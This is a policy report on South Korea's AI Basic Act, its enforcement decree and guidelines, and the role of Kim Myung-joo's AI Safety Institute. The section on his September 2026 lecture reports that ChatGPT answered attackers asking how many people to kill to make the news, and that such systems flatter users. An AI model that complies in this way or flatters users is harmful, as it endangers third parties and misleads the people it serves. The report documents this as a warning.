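# Kim Myung-joo on South Korea's AI Basic Act and the Role of the AI Safety Institute

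## The institute opens and the law passes, November to December 2024

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on artificial intelligence, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The law offers state support to the AI industry and places duties on companies that develop AI or build products on it. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. A month before the vote, the ministry opened the Korea AI Safety Institute, a research body that studies the dangers of AI systems and develops tests for them. The institute's founding director, Kim Myung-joo, contributed to the legislation and runs a body named in it, but he does not enforce it, and much of what he has said about the law reflects that position.

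Kim is a computer scientist with three degrees from Seoul National University. When the ministry chose him, he was professor of information security at Seoul Women's University and known as a specialist in AI ethics and trustworthiness. The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024) dates the appointment to 12 November 2024 and gives a term of three years. Since 2019 he has led a research centre on the security and ethics of AI. The institute's biography of him, on Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* page, credits him with introducing the "Seoul PACT", Korea's first declaration of AI ethics, named for publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. It also credits him with significant contributions to the legislation of the AI Basic Act "in various capacities", without giving details. Some reports, including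 MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) and The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024), spell his name Kim Myuhng-joo.

### From the Seoul summit to Pangyo

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international meeting on AI safety, and Britain, the United States and Japan each set up a safety institute. In May 2024, South Korea and Britain hosted the follow-up, the AI Seoul Summit, where the leaders of ten nations adopted a joint declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The Korean government announced at the summit that it would set up its own institute within the year. The Asia Business Daily reported that the government wanted to gain a leading place in the global AI race and to limit the harm AI might do. Kim repeated both aims in November 2024.

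Within days Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, announced that the institute would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory, as reported in Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). Lee spoke of public anxiety about AI and the need to tell good applications from bad ones, but these reasons for wanting an institute hardly explain why he chose ETRI. He most likely chose it for practical reasons. No statute yet provided for a safety institute, and the AI bill of that time lapsed later the same year. ETRI already existed, had public funding and employed engineers it could lend.

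The institute opened with eight staff, all on loan, and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. Even then, it would have less than a quarter of the staff of the British institute, which was a year older and had about 130 people. The Asia Business Daily, which reported these figures from the opening, linked the staff shortage to the institute's status as an ETRI affiliate. It added that British salaries reportedly ran as high as 200 million won a year, which made it easier to hire good people. The organisation chart on Korea AISI's *Organization* page shows a broad remit, with one section for policy and international work, one for identifying risks and evaluating systems, and one for basic research.

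### What Kim said on opening day

The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, south of Seoul. Kim's message that day was mostly for companies. "We will be a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency," he told reporters, and he promised that Korean AI firms would meet no obstacles when they went abroad. According to The Korea Times, he said in his speech at the ceremony that the institute's job was to help local firms reduce risks that could make them less competitive in world markets.

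He tied the pending bill to the same purpose, hoping it would pass and be compatible with the European Union's AI Act, adopted earlier that year. The week before, he had been in San Francisco for the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a ten-member group chaired by the United States. There he had talked with European officials about possible ways for Korean firms to obtain regulatory exemptions when entering the European market. These were only talks, and the EU alone could grant an exemption. Kim's research institute in Pangyo had little to offer in return beyond its technical work. The talks show that he was already connecting domestic rules with sales abroad, an argument he later made at greater length.

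What did he think the dangers were? The Asia Business Daily's report of the opening, without putting the list expressly in Kim's mouth, sorts the risks of AI into three groups:

- technical limitations, such as malfunctions, bias and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact);
- loss of control, under which it lists AI that copies itself without human direction, AI weapons and superintelligence;
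- human misuse, such as harmful information, hacking and deepfakes (synthetic images, video or sound that pass for real).

Korean policy circles were already using this grouping. Two months earlier, Yoo, Noh and colleagues at the Software Policy & Research Institute had described the risks of AI in nearly the same terms. The list is broad, and its groups call for very different work. Testing for bias requires a good set of questions and someone to mark the answers, while testing for loss of control requires access to the most capable models and people who know how to draw dangerous behaviour out of them.

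The first projects Kim announced were closer to everyday harms and left the loss-of-control group for later. The government had already budgeted for countermeasures against deepfakes in 2025, so the institute would run safety evaluations in that area, and Kim spoke of exchanging watermarking and labelling techniques with other countries. Korea would also join Japan and Singapore in studying why AI answers the same question differently across languages and cultural settings. These were sensible places to start for an institute of eight people.

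On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research institutes signed a memorandum to work with the institute on research, policy and evaluation. They included the internet companies Naver and Kakao, the telecommunications company KT, Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Kim said that each member of the consortium had presented what it could contribute, and that the members would share solutions so that safety regulations did not become obstacles. The arrangement gave a very small institute expertise it could not have hired. It also made partners of some of the companies whose systems such an institute would want to test. The institute could learn a great deal from these partners, but depending on them left it badly placed to put pressure on them.

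### Nineteen bills become one

Kim had reason to be hopeful about the bill. On 26 November, the day before the institute opened, the Assembly's science committee had merged 19 AI bills into one. Five came from the ruling party, twelve came from the opposition and two had sponsors from both, according to *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a note on the bill's passage by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

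Lawmakers in the previous Assembly had introduced eleven AI bills, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. Civic groups opposed its principle of "allow first, regulate later", and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended. The new Assembly dropped the principle and renamed the most closely regulated category from "high-risk" to "high-impact" AI.

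The final votes came during a political crisis. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December and withdrew it, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The merged bill cleared the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. APC, an international network of civil society groups, complained that the review subcommittee had held only two meetings on a law with so many contentious points, and that no lawmaker had fought for citizens' safety and rights against the interests of AI companies.

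Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, also finds the process hasty, though from a nearly opposite position. He argues that the ministry wanted a law quickly and cared less whether its parts fitted together. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is not a neutral observer, since he advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and has since worked on proposals to amend the Act. But the minutes support his claim of haste. The chairman of the judiciary committee said that the Assembly should pass the bill first and fix any incomplete parts by amendment. After the vote, the new science minister, Yoo Sang-im, similarly called the enactment a beginning and promised that the detailed rules would follow quickly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*.

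### Promotion and regulation in one statute

In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the law's purposes in Article 1 are to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. The rest of the law reflects the same mix of purposes. Articles 6 to 12 cover policymaking, including a national AI plan every three years and a committee under the president. Articles 13 to 26 cover support for industry through research money, training data, data centres and help for small firms. Only six articles, 31 to 36, set out the binding duties on companies.

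Park calls the combination logrolling, a trade in which each side votes for the other's provisions. Industry got its support measures, civic groups and progressive lawmakers got legal duties, and perhaps neither half would have passed alone. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology, approves of most of the strategy and much of the industrial policy, but warns that with everything in one statute, a bad rule can undermine the good parts. Like the law, Kim promotes both safety and the export industry.

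The duties fall into three groups. Under the transparency duty, companies must tell users when a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must label what generative AI produces. The safety duty applies to systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Their operators must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the minister. The third group covers high-impact AI, meaning systems in listed areas such as hiring, lending and health care that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. For these systems, companies need a plan for managing risks, human oversight and, as far as technically feasible, a way to explain the system's results. Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in Korea.

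The Act passed in December 2024 did not set the amount of computation that would trigger the safety duty. It left the exact scope of "high-impact" AI and the form of the labels to an enforcement decree and guidelines that the ministry had yet to write. The Act only partly achieved the compatibility with the EU that Kim wanted. Like the EU law, it regulates AI according to risk, but it has no list of prohibited uses and its penalties are much milder.

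The science ministry enforces the law. Under Article 40, the minister can investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct them. Article 43 sets fines of up to 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. According to Shin & Kim, only three things can draw a fine: failing to tell users in advance that a product runs on AI, failing to appoint a representative if the company is foreign, and disobeying one of the minister's orders. A developer that neglects the safety duty can therefore be fined only if the ministry investigates and issues an order, and the developer ignores it.

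### Article 12

Article 12 of the Act covers the institute. It is meant to be a specialised body that protects people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the vote, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024). According to ITIF, the institute analyses risks, develops standards and technologies for safety evaluation, and cooperates with other countries. It operates under the science ministry.

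These are the tasks of a research body, and the Act gives the regulatory powers to the minister. The official English version, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), lists Article 12 in the chapter on policy machinery, alongside the presidential committee and an AI policy centre. The duties on companies come two chapters later, followed by the provisions on investigations and fines. Companies ask the minister if they are unsure whether a system counts as high-impact, and developers report to the minister on their safety measures. In Park's translation, the duties in Articles 31 to 35 do not require a company to give the institute a model for testing, either before or after release.

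Article 12 is less clear about whether the institute may test models already on the market. ITIF wants the Assembly to amend the article so that the institute may evaluate AI systems in use, follow up failures and publish its findings, which suggests that the current text does not clearly authorize this. But developing evaluation methods requires trying them on real systems, so testing with a company's consent seems to fit the article as it stands. The article gives the institute no power to test without that consent. The ministry may be able to pass some of its work to other bodies under Article 39, which covers delegating authority and entrusting tasks, but it could presumably take that work back.

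Kim said the institute would not be a regulator, which closely matches the position the Assembly gave it a month later. For companies, though, the institute is not fully separate from the regulator, because the ministry that runs it can also investigate and fine them. Article 12 did not take effect until January 2026, so the institute worked for almost fourteen months without a statutory basis, relying on a government decision and staff on loan from ETRI.

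## Writing the criteria for high-impact, generative and high-performance AI, 2025

In January 2025, two weeks after the Assembly passed the Act, Kim was already working on what it had left open. He said in Asia Economy's interview *AI Safety Research Director* that criteria for "advanced AI" and "high-impact AI" still had to be set, and that companies needed guidelines. The English text is a rough translation that puts the Paris AI summit in June, although it took place in February and the article's own subheading has Kim attending "next month". "Advanced AI" is almost certainly the translator's phrase for the systems under Article 32, which are trained with an exceptional amount of computation and which lawyers writing in English usually call high-performance AI.

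Kim also said he would act as a "Sherpa" who helps companies over the barriers to offering AI services worldwide. He had also talked about foreign markets on opening day. Korea AISI uses the word for itself too, and its leadership page describes a "trusted, experienced companion" that deals with risks before they cause harm. According to its *AI Safety Policy*, the institute advises companies on international evaluations, certification and foreign regulations.

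The institute could offer little guidance on South Korea's own rules until the ministry wrote the details. In the meantime, Kim planned to work with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao on a "risk management system" to find, analyse and reduce dangers that, he said, even the developers did not fully understand. The same steps later appeared in the duties for both high-impact and high-performance AI, but this is weak evidence of the institute's influence because risk management standards nearly everywhere use them.

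### Decree, notices and guidelines

The science ministry filled the gaps with an enforcement decree, two notices and five guidelines. The decree is binding and sets the main thresholds and procedures. The notices rank below it; one covers the safety duty and the other covers the responsibilities of companies with high-impact AI. The guidelines give methods, examples and forms but are not binding, as Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains.

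The ministry presented a draft decree on 8 September 2025 and published drafts of the notices and guidelines on 17 September. A formal comment period on the decree ran from 12 November to 22 December. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2026), the president signed the final version on 21 January 2026, one day before the law took effect. Companies had seen drafts for four months by then but had almost no time to review the final text.

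Announcing its November draft, the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT said it had put promotion ahead of regulation and kept requirements to the minimum. One resulting rule prevents duplicate work by treating a company that has already met a comparable duty under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, as having met it under the AI Basic Act.

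The Act's duties fall on companies it calls "AI business operators". 이광욱 (2026), a lawyer at the Seoul firm Hwawoo, writes in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that an online shop is an operator if it connects a purchased language model to its customer-service chatbot. A company does not become an operator just because its staff use a chatbot to summarise internal documents.

### High-impact AI

The Act lists ten areas in which AI may count as high-impact, and the government can add others by decree:

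- energy supply
- the production of drinking water
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- the analysis of biometric data, such as faces and fingerprints, for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on who qualifies for a service
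- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The first step is to check whether a system falls in one of these areas, and the second is to assess how seriously it could affect someone's life, safety or basic rights. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen treats the second step as something the guidelines introduced, because the statute seemed to him to cover all AI in the listed areas. But the definition in CSET's translation contains both conditions, so the guidelines only spell out a test that was already in the Act.

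For the second step, a company considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how much the AI adds to the risk people already face without it. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) gives these factors from the September draft. The details differ by area. A medical device's status depends on its class under the digital medical products law. In transport, DigitalToday reported that the government's position in January 2026 was that fully autonomous vehicles, those at Level 4 or above, are covered.

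In many areas, whether an AI system falls in the category depends on what people do with its output. According to Eichen, it generally does not if someone with proper authority really reviews the output and makes the final decision. A review that is only a formality probably leaves the system in the category.

이근우 (2026), another lawyer at Hwawoo, illustrates the test with two hiring tools in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. One corrects spelling in CVs, and the other scores and ranks applicants. He places both in the hiring area, so both pass the first step, though the spelling corrector arguably fails it because it makes no "judgment or evaluation" about anybody. The corrector fails the second step because it doesn't change the hiring decision, so it is not high-impact. The ranking tool passes because it in effect picks who is rejected, and losing a job opportunity is serious for the applicant.

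A recruiter's final say can keep the ranking tool out of the category only if the recruiter exercises it in practice. Reading every CV and often departing from the ranking may be enough, but copying the ranking is not, even if a person's name is in the approval box. 이근우 warns that a screen with only an "approve" button leaves a record of how little was reviewed.

This makes sense as an incentive, because a company can avoid the heavier duties by giving people real control. But it is hard to check from outside, because the company makes the first assessment itself and has good reason to describe its recruiters as attentive.

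Article 33 requires that assessment before a product is offered. 이근우 advises companies to record their reasons even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise they cannot prove they did the assessment. A company that is still unsure can send the ministry an overview of the product and its training data and ask for confirmation. The November draft gave the ministry 30 days to answer, extendable once by another 30. A panel of experts may advise the ministry, but the ministry's answer does not bind a court.

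Once a system counts as high-impact, Article 34 requires the company to manage its risks, explain its results and keep it under human oversight. The explanation must cover the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data. The company must also have measures to protect users and keep records of everything it does under the article for five years. It must publish the main points, with the supervisor's name and contact details, but may leave out trade secrets.

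Under the guidelines, as Eichen describes them, the developer of the CV-ranking tool would document the training data, test the model and build in ways for a person to stop it. The company offering the tool to employers would test it in actual use, take complaints and explain results to users. If that company has not materially changed the tool, it can adopt the developer's measures for risk, explanation and user protection, but it must handle supervision and records itself. A start-up that builds its ranking tool on a general-purpose language model cannot do this, because putting the model into a high-impact system makes it a developer too, with both sets of duties.

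Article 35, on impact assessments, is less strict. Companies "shall endeavor" to assess how a high-impact system affects basic rights, which Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* interprets as voluntary. Companies still have a commercial reason to do the assessment, because public bodies must give priority to products that have had one. For the ranking tool, the company would identify job seekers as the affected group and equality as the right at stake, check for discrimination between men and women, and explain how it would prevent or repair the harm. The ministry's own examples include an almost identical case.

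### Generative AI

The transparency duty in Article 31 covers far more companies because it applies to ordinary chatbots and image generators. A company can give the advance notice in a contract, a manual or the terms of use, or on the screen.

Generated output can carry a label that people see or hear, or one that only machines read, such as a hidden watermark or metadata (information stored in the file alongside its content). A company that uses only the machine-readable kind must still tell the user once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. Bae, Kim & Lee summarised the September guideline as requiring labels that both people and machines could read, so the rule may have loosened during drafting.

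The labeling requirement also depends on where the output ends up. A logo or on-screen notice is enough for output that stays inside a chatbot or game, but if users can download or share the output, the label must be attached to it.

A stricter rule applies to realistic fakes, meaning AI-generated sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality. Companies cannot rely on a hidden watermark alone, because users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made the content. A video needs a visible logo from beginning to end, according to Eichen. Companies must take account of users' age and physical condition, which presumably means a small logo is not enough for an audience with poor eyesight. Artistic works may carry a less intrusive notice where a prominent one would spoil them.

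A company does not have to give notice or add labels if the use of AI is already obvious, for instance from the product's name, or if the company uses the AI only for internal work.

The labeling duty also has a gap for deepfakes, which Kim had made one of the institute's first subjects. The duty applies to the company that provides the service, and according to Shin & Kim, the Act places no obligations on users. A person who makes a fake video, crops out the logo and posts it therefore doesn't breach this law, though other laws may apply. A company that leaves the label off a deepfake would also not be fined immediately, but would first be ordered to correct it.

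### High-performance AI

Article 32, the safety duty, is meant for the most capable models. It applies only if three conditions all hold: the developer used at least 10^26 computing operations in total to train the system, the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Because the last two conditions are matters of judgment, a developer above the computing threshold has some room to argue that the duty does not apply.

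Several English accounts, including the translated press release, mistakenly give the threshold as operations "per second". The threshold is the total number of operations over the whole of training, not the speed of the computer. A data centre performing 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Developers can estimate the total before they build anything. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is

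training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change.

For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25, a little under half the threshold. The developer would need to train it on about 33 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. A model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens comes to 2.4 × 10^26, well above the threshold, and its developer must then consider the other two conditions.

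Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula should count only the active parameters. If the second model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total computation would fall to 2.4 × 10^25, below the threshold. The formula also covers only the main training run, while the Korean rule refers to cumulative computation, so any later training that counts has to be added.

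According to Baker Botts, the September draft of the safety guideline allowed measurement by theoretical estimates, empirical or statistical methods, or hardware logs. The rule of thumb is a theoretical estimate, though the law firm's summary gives no formula. Logs should be more reliable because they record what the machines did, but the developer holds them.

The ministry justified the 10^26 threshold by citing American practice, including California's law on frontier AI, and the pace of technical progress. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. Kim had hoped for compatibility with the EU, but the ministry chose the American threshold. The 500-billion-parameter model is above the EU threshold but below the Korean one. The higher threshold at home saves little work for a Korean company that wants to sell in Europe.

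It also meant that the duty applied to no one at first. At a briefing on 17 September 2025, the ministry said that no model in Korea or abroad yet met the standard, though it expected some would soon, according to Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. The government can revise the figure as the technology develops.

According to Eichen's account of the final rules, a developer that does meet all three conditions must look for dangers through research, past incidents and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A group independent of the development, business and marketing teams then assesses the risks, with updates every quarter. After each fix, the group must repeat the assessment to see whether the fix worked.

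The developer also needs a team for safety incidents, such as a major malfunction, a leak of sensitive data or a loss of control. The developer must report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its response within seven days and report on the resolution within 15. These reporting rules seem to have become stricter since September, when Baker Botts described a seven-day deadline for serious incidents. The developer must also submit documents on its safety measures within three months of the finding that a model qualifies, and again within a month if a change raises the risk or new risks appear.

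All of these reports go to the ministry. The institute has a section for evaluating AI systems, but the rules do not require anyone to send the institute the documents closest to its work.

### The institute's part in the drafting

The ministry issued the decree, notices and guidelines. It said a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts worked on the rules and that it gathered opinions in 74 meetings, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. That account does not mention the institute. The institute's staff work at a state-funded laboratory, so they would not normally count as private-sector experts.

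Two reports together suggest, indirectly, that people from the institute worked on at least some of the texts. When the law came into force, the ministry opened a support desk for companies' questions. DigitalToday reported that the desk consisted of experts who had helped draft the rules, and MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026) listed the institute among the organisations that supplied its staff. The reports do not show which texts these people worked on or how much influence they had. The institute's claim that Kim contributed to the legislation does not settle this either, because it concerns the Act itself.

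Kim's connection with the desk is better documented. DigitalToday reported that he attended its opening on 22 January 2026 with the ministry's second vice minister and the heads of two industry and standards bodies. His institute was by then helping to guide companies through South Korea's rules, a year after he had promised to guide them abroad.

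## Regulation and innovation in the law's first year, 2026

Before he led the AI Safety Institute, Kim was already arguing that AI rules could help Korean companies. In April 2024, while an earlier AI bill was pending in the National Assembly, he warned that companies from a "regulatory blind spot" might meet unexpected obstacles in markets such as Europe. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Framework Law Must Be Hastened for Global Competition* introduces him as president of the International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association. In November 2026 he was still making much the same case, and by then he was also citing his institute's test results.

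### The export argument

Kim argues that a company that wants to sell in Europe must follow the EU's AI Act whatever South Korea's National Assembly does, so a lack of Korean rules only postpones the work of complying. He also said in 2024 that the EU law was less purely regulatory than it looked, because it also had provisions for promoting AI. He recommended following the European method, which defines AI abstractly in the statute and leaves the details to enforcement rules. The Assembly did roughly that eight months later.

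Kim said common norms at home would save companies from redeveloping their AI for foreign regulations or being shut out. A company can record the origin of its training data cheaply if it does so from the start. If a European customer first asks for those records after the launch, the company may have to reconstruct them or even retrain the model. Kim gave no figures for the saving, which depends on how far the Korean and foreign rules overlap. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that Korea's labeling duties largely match the EU's, though they are narrower. The rules for the largest models overlap less, because the EU's computing threshold is ten times lower. Korea also has no list of banned uses, so a company could meet every Korean duty and still have a product that it cannot sell in Europe.

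Kim Myung-joo said on 19 November 2026 that evaluation in Korea must not put another burden on companies (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, ZDNet Korea). He wanted results obtained in Korea to count abroad. The AI Safety Institute plans to align its criteria and methods with those of major countries so that companies do not have to repeat much the same test in each.

This argument works best for exporters. A company that sells hospital software only in Korea has no European regulator to prepare for, so the argument gives it no commercial reason to want the AI Basic Act. The head of one AI start-up, speaking anonymously in the same 2024 article, feared that regulation would undermine the market before companies had shown that AI was worth the investment, but still wanted some legal basis for selling AI.

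The argument also depends on foreign rules taking effect on time. In 2024 the newspaper expected full enforcement of the EU law from 2026. Lee's (2026) review for the Stimson Center, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, notes that the EU has run into delays and gives August 2027 as the date for its rules on high-risk AI. Each delay makes it harder to justify preparing early on commercial grounds alone.

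### The September lecture

On 9 September 2026 Kim lectured in Seoul on a "sustainable AI safety ecosystem", at a conference hosted by the science ministry and the newspaper Financial News. According to 연 (2026), in *"몇 명 죽여야 뉴스 나와?"…AI가 답했다, 커지는 'AI 안전' 경고*, he said that before a mass shooting in Canada earlier that year, the attackers had asked ChatGPT how many people they would have to kill to make the news, and it had answered. The quoted question mentions the news in 50 states, so the account may combine two cases. Kim said that such systems flatter their users to keep them satisfied, and that this can become a threat to other people.

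He also worried about the fairness of a proposal to let AI mark written answers in Korea's university entrance exam, and the report cites a British case in which a grading system favoured pupils from private schools. He spoke too of people who mistake an AI's abilities for their own, treat it as a god, or can no longer decide anything without it.

Kim quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer and Nobel laureate, as predicting that AI would bring greater benefits than any earlier technology but that people would have to spend twice those benefits on its side effects. Taken literally, this would make AI a net loss, but Kim seems to have been stressing the side effects more than the exact ratio. According to 연's second report of the lecture, he called a collapse of trust caused by AI a national risk and warned against playing up only the technology's advantages.

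This argument for safety rules is broader than the one about exports. It applies to companies that sell only in Korea, and it would hold even if no other country had an AI law. But it is harder to reconcile with the promise of no extra burden. If people's ability to tell real from fake is a national concern, some burdens on companies are probably worth imposing, including ones that don't help them sell their products.

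### A year without fines

The law's first year is a weak test of whether rules help or hurt companies, because the government limited enforcement. It announced a grace period of at least one year from 22 January 2026, during which the ministry generally holds off on investigations and fines and offers advice and training. The law's duties still apply during this period. According to Jie, the government may extend it, depending on international standards and the market.

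Support for leniency had grown well before the law took effect. Bae Kyung-hoon, a former head of LG AI Research, said at his confirmation hearing for science minister that he favoured suspending the fines (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*). At least one lawmaker wanted to delay the law itself until January 2029, according to Lee.

The fines are small, capped at 30 million won. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing a government inspection as one of the grounds for a fine.

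Foreign companies with more than 1 trillion won in annual revenue are among those that must appoint a representative. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue, or about 16 minutes of sales. The EU's maximum fine of 35 million euros is roughly 2,000 times the Korean one. Lee wants higher penalties and phased enforcement instead of a longer grace period.

The duties also had few companies to apply to. Jie reports that in January 2026 the government believed no Korean service yet counted as high-impact AI and knew of no model that the safety duty covered. If so, the transparency duty was the only one of the three main groups with any practical effect at the start. The first year therefore provides little evidence about the cost of enforcement, and the questions that companies asked are more informative.

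### What companies found unclear

조 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online requests for advice by late September. Of these, 212 (46%) were about the transparency duty and 117 (25%) about whether a system counted as high-impact AI. The total averages fewer than 60 requests a month, which is low for a law that applies to any online shop with a chatbot.

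Most companies may have found the guidelines clear, or most may not have looked at them. The first explanation is hard to believe because 98% of the 101 Korean AI start-ups in a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey, which Lee cites, did not feel ready to comply. However, they answered before the final decree existed, so some were unready because they were waiting for it. Yoo (2026), in *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, complained that the ministry had not released key decrees and guidelines in advance. That criticism is fair about the final texts, but companies had seen drafts. A Financial News editorial from the same week, *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), welcomed the law and urged the government to prevent confusion among businesses.

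Much of the later confusion concerned hidden watermarks. Companies objected that they have little reason to use one, since they must tell users about the AI anyway. A lawyer whom 조 quotes saw another problem in the statute, which places the labelling duty on AI business operators without distinguishing visible labels from invisible ones. For example, a small company whose app makes profile pictures with a purchased image model must label them, but often only the model's developer can embed a watermark.

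The questions about high-impact AI concerned the words "significant impact" in the definition. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said that people can judge this differently depending on their point of view. He wants the test set out in the statute or another binding regulation, because companies need to predict how it will apply to them. Some wanted a clearer definition of an "AI system" first. ITIF had objected to that definition a year earlier, saying it could cover statistical models in spreadsheets. It proposed limiting the term to machine-learning systems whose parameters are unknown to the provider or user.

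These complaints bear on Kim's second step, because solving a problem at home first is cheaper only if a company can find out what the problem is. A company that guesses wrong about a label may have to change its product once for South Korea and again for the EU.

### Bills on the labelling duty

According to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), lawmakers proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Two would change the labelling duty.

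Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 colleagues would exempt simple editing, such as correcting colours or generating a background, from labelling. Few people would miss a label on a colour correction, but generated backgrounds are riskier because they can place a politician at a meeting he never attended. The exemption would need to keep the stricter rule for realistic fakes.

Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would divide the duty between model developers, who would add a machine-readable mark, and companies offering services built on the models, which would add a mark that users can recognise. In the profile-picture example, the developer would embed the watermark and the app company would add a visible notice. This assigns the technical work to the companies with the technical means to do it. However, it may not reduce the app company's work, since that company can now choose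 a hidden mark and a single notice. It also relies on model developers outside Korea adding their marks. A bill dividing the duty in this way was still in committee in late September.

The number of AI bills also creates some uncertainty. 조 reported in November 2026 that lawmakers in the current Assembly had proposed 477 AI-related bills, at more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate. On 6 November the presidential AI strategy committee adopted a framework that centres on the AI Basic Act and sets principles for other ministries' AI laws. The committee's vice chairman, Ha Jung-woo, said the framework should make the rules predictable for companies and reassure the public.

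### Critics of the duties

ITIF, which favours light regulation, thinks the Act measures the wrong things. It argues that malicious users can remove labels, and that foreign websites carry unlabelled fakes that Korean users may then take for genuine. It also argues that labels do not address the fraud, theft or disinformation behind a fake. ITIF proposes voluntary standards for recording the source and history of any file, whether a person or an AI made it, and separate rules for particular harms, such as deception in election campaigns.

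It objects to computing thresholds for similar reasons. The amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to how people will use it. A vision model can be powerful with far less computation than a language model needs, and a little further training can change a model's behaviour. Better chips and algorithms also make any fixed threshold outdated. The Korean rule partly meets this objection, because computation is only one of its three conditions, so a huge but harmless model can escape the duty. However, the duty does not cover a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

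Kim defends the threshold by noting that the EU uses one too. That similarity may be convenient for exporters, but it does not answer ITIF's objection that a threshold is a poor guide to danger. Kim and ITIF agree more on the remedy. ITIF would replace much of the paperwork for high-impact AI with measurable standards and have the institute test systems already in use. Kim also wants to judge AI by how it behaves in tests.

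Other critics find the law too weak. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece published by the privacy association IAPP about the September 2025 draft decree, privacy counsel Min argues that the ministry postponed the law's consequences and then reduced its reach. The ministry added nothing to the statutory list of high-impact areas, set a high computing threshold and required only very large foreign companies to appoint a representative. It described the intended effect of its grace period as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min expects real oversight of AI to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which an active agency enforces.

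Some of this is overstated. Min expected a grace period of several years, but the government has so far promised at least one year. Min also writes that companies using another developer's AI don't have to do anything if the developer has complied, but the final guidelines still require them to handle supervision and records for high-impact systems. The main criticism does hold for 2026, when a company that ignored its duties faced almost no financial risk.

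The lack of enforcement weakens Kim's argument less than one might expect, because an exporter's incentive comes from foreign law. It still weakens the argument, because a foreign regulator has little reason to trust a company's record of compliance with rules that nobody enforces. In *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해* (박상혁, 2026), an interview from 4 December, Jeon Chang-bae says that South Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China and needs a central body concerned with safety. Jeon now chairs the ethics association that Kim led in 2024.

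Chang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights in Seoul, says in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* that the ministry shut civil society out of the drafting. She says the resulting law centres on supporting industry and has serious gaps on human rights and safety. The Act provides for assessments of AI's effect on basic rights, but Chang says the ministry never consulted the National Human Rights Commission about them and reviews them behind closed doors with its affiliated agencies. She wants AI policy treated as social policy, with workers and citizens involved. Her institute belongs to a coalition of civic groups that formed in March 2026 and works mainly on the Act.

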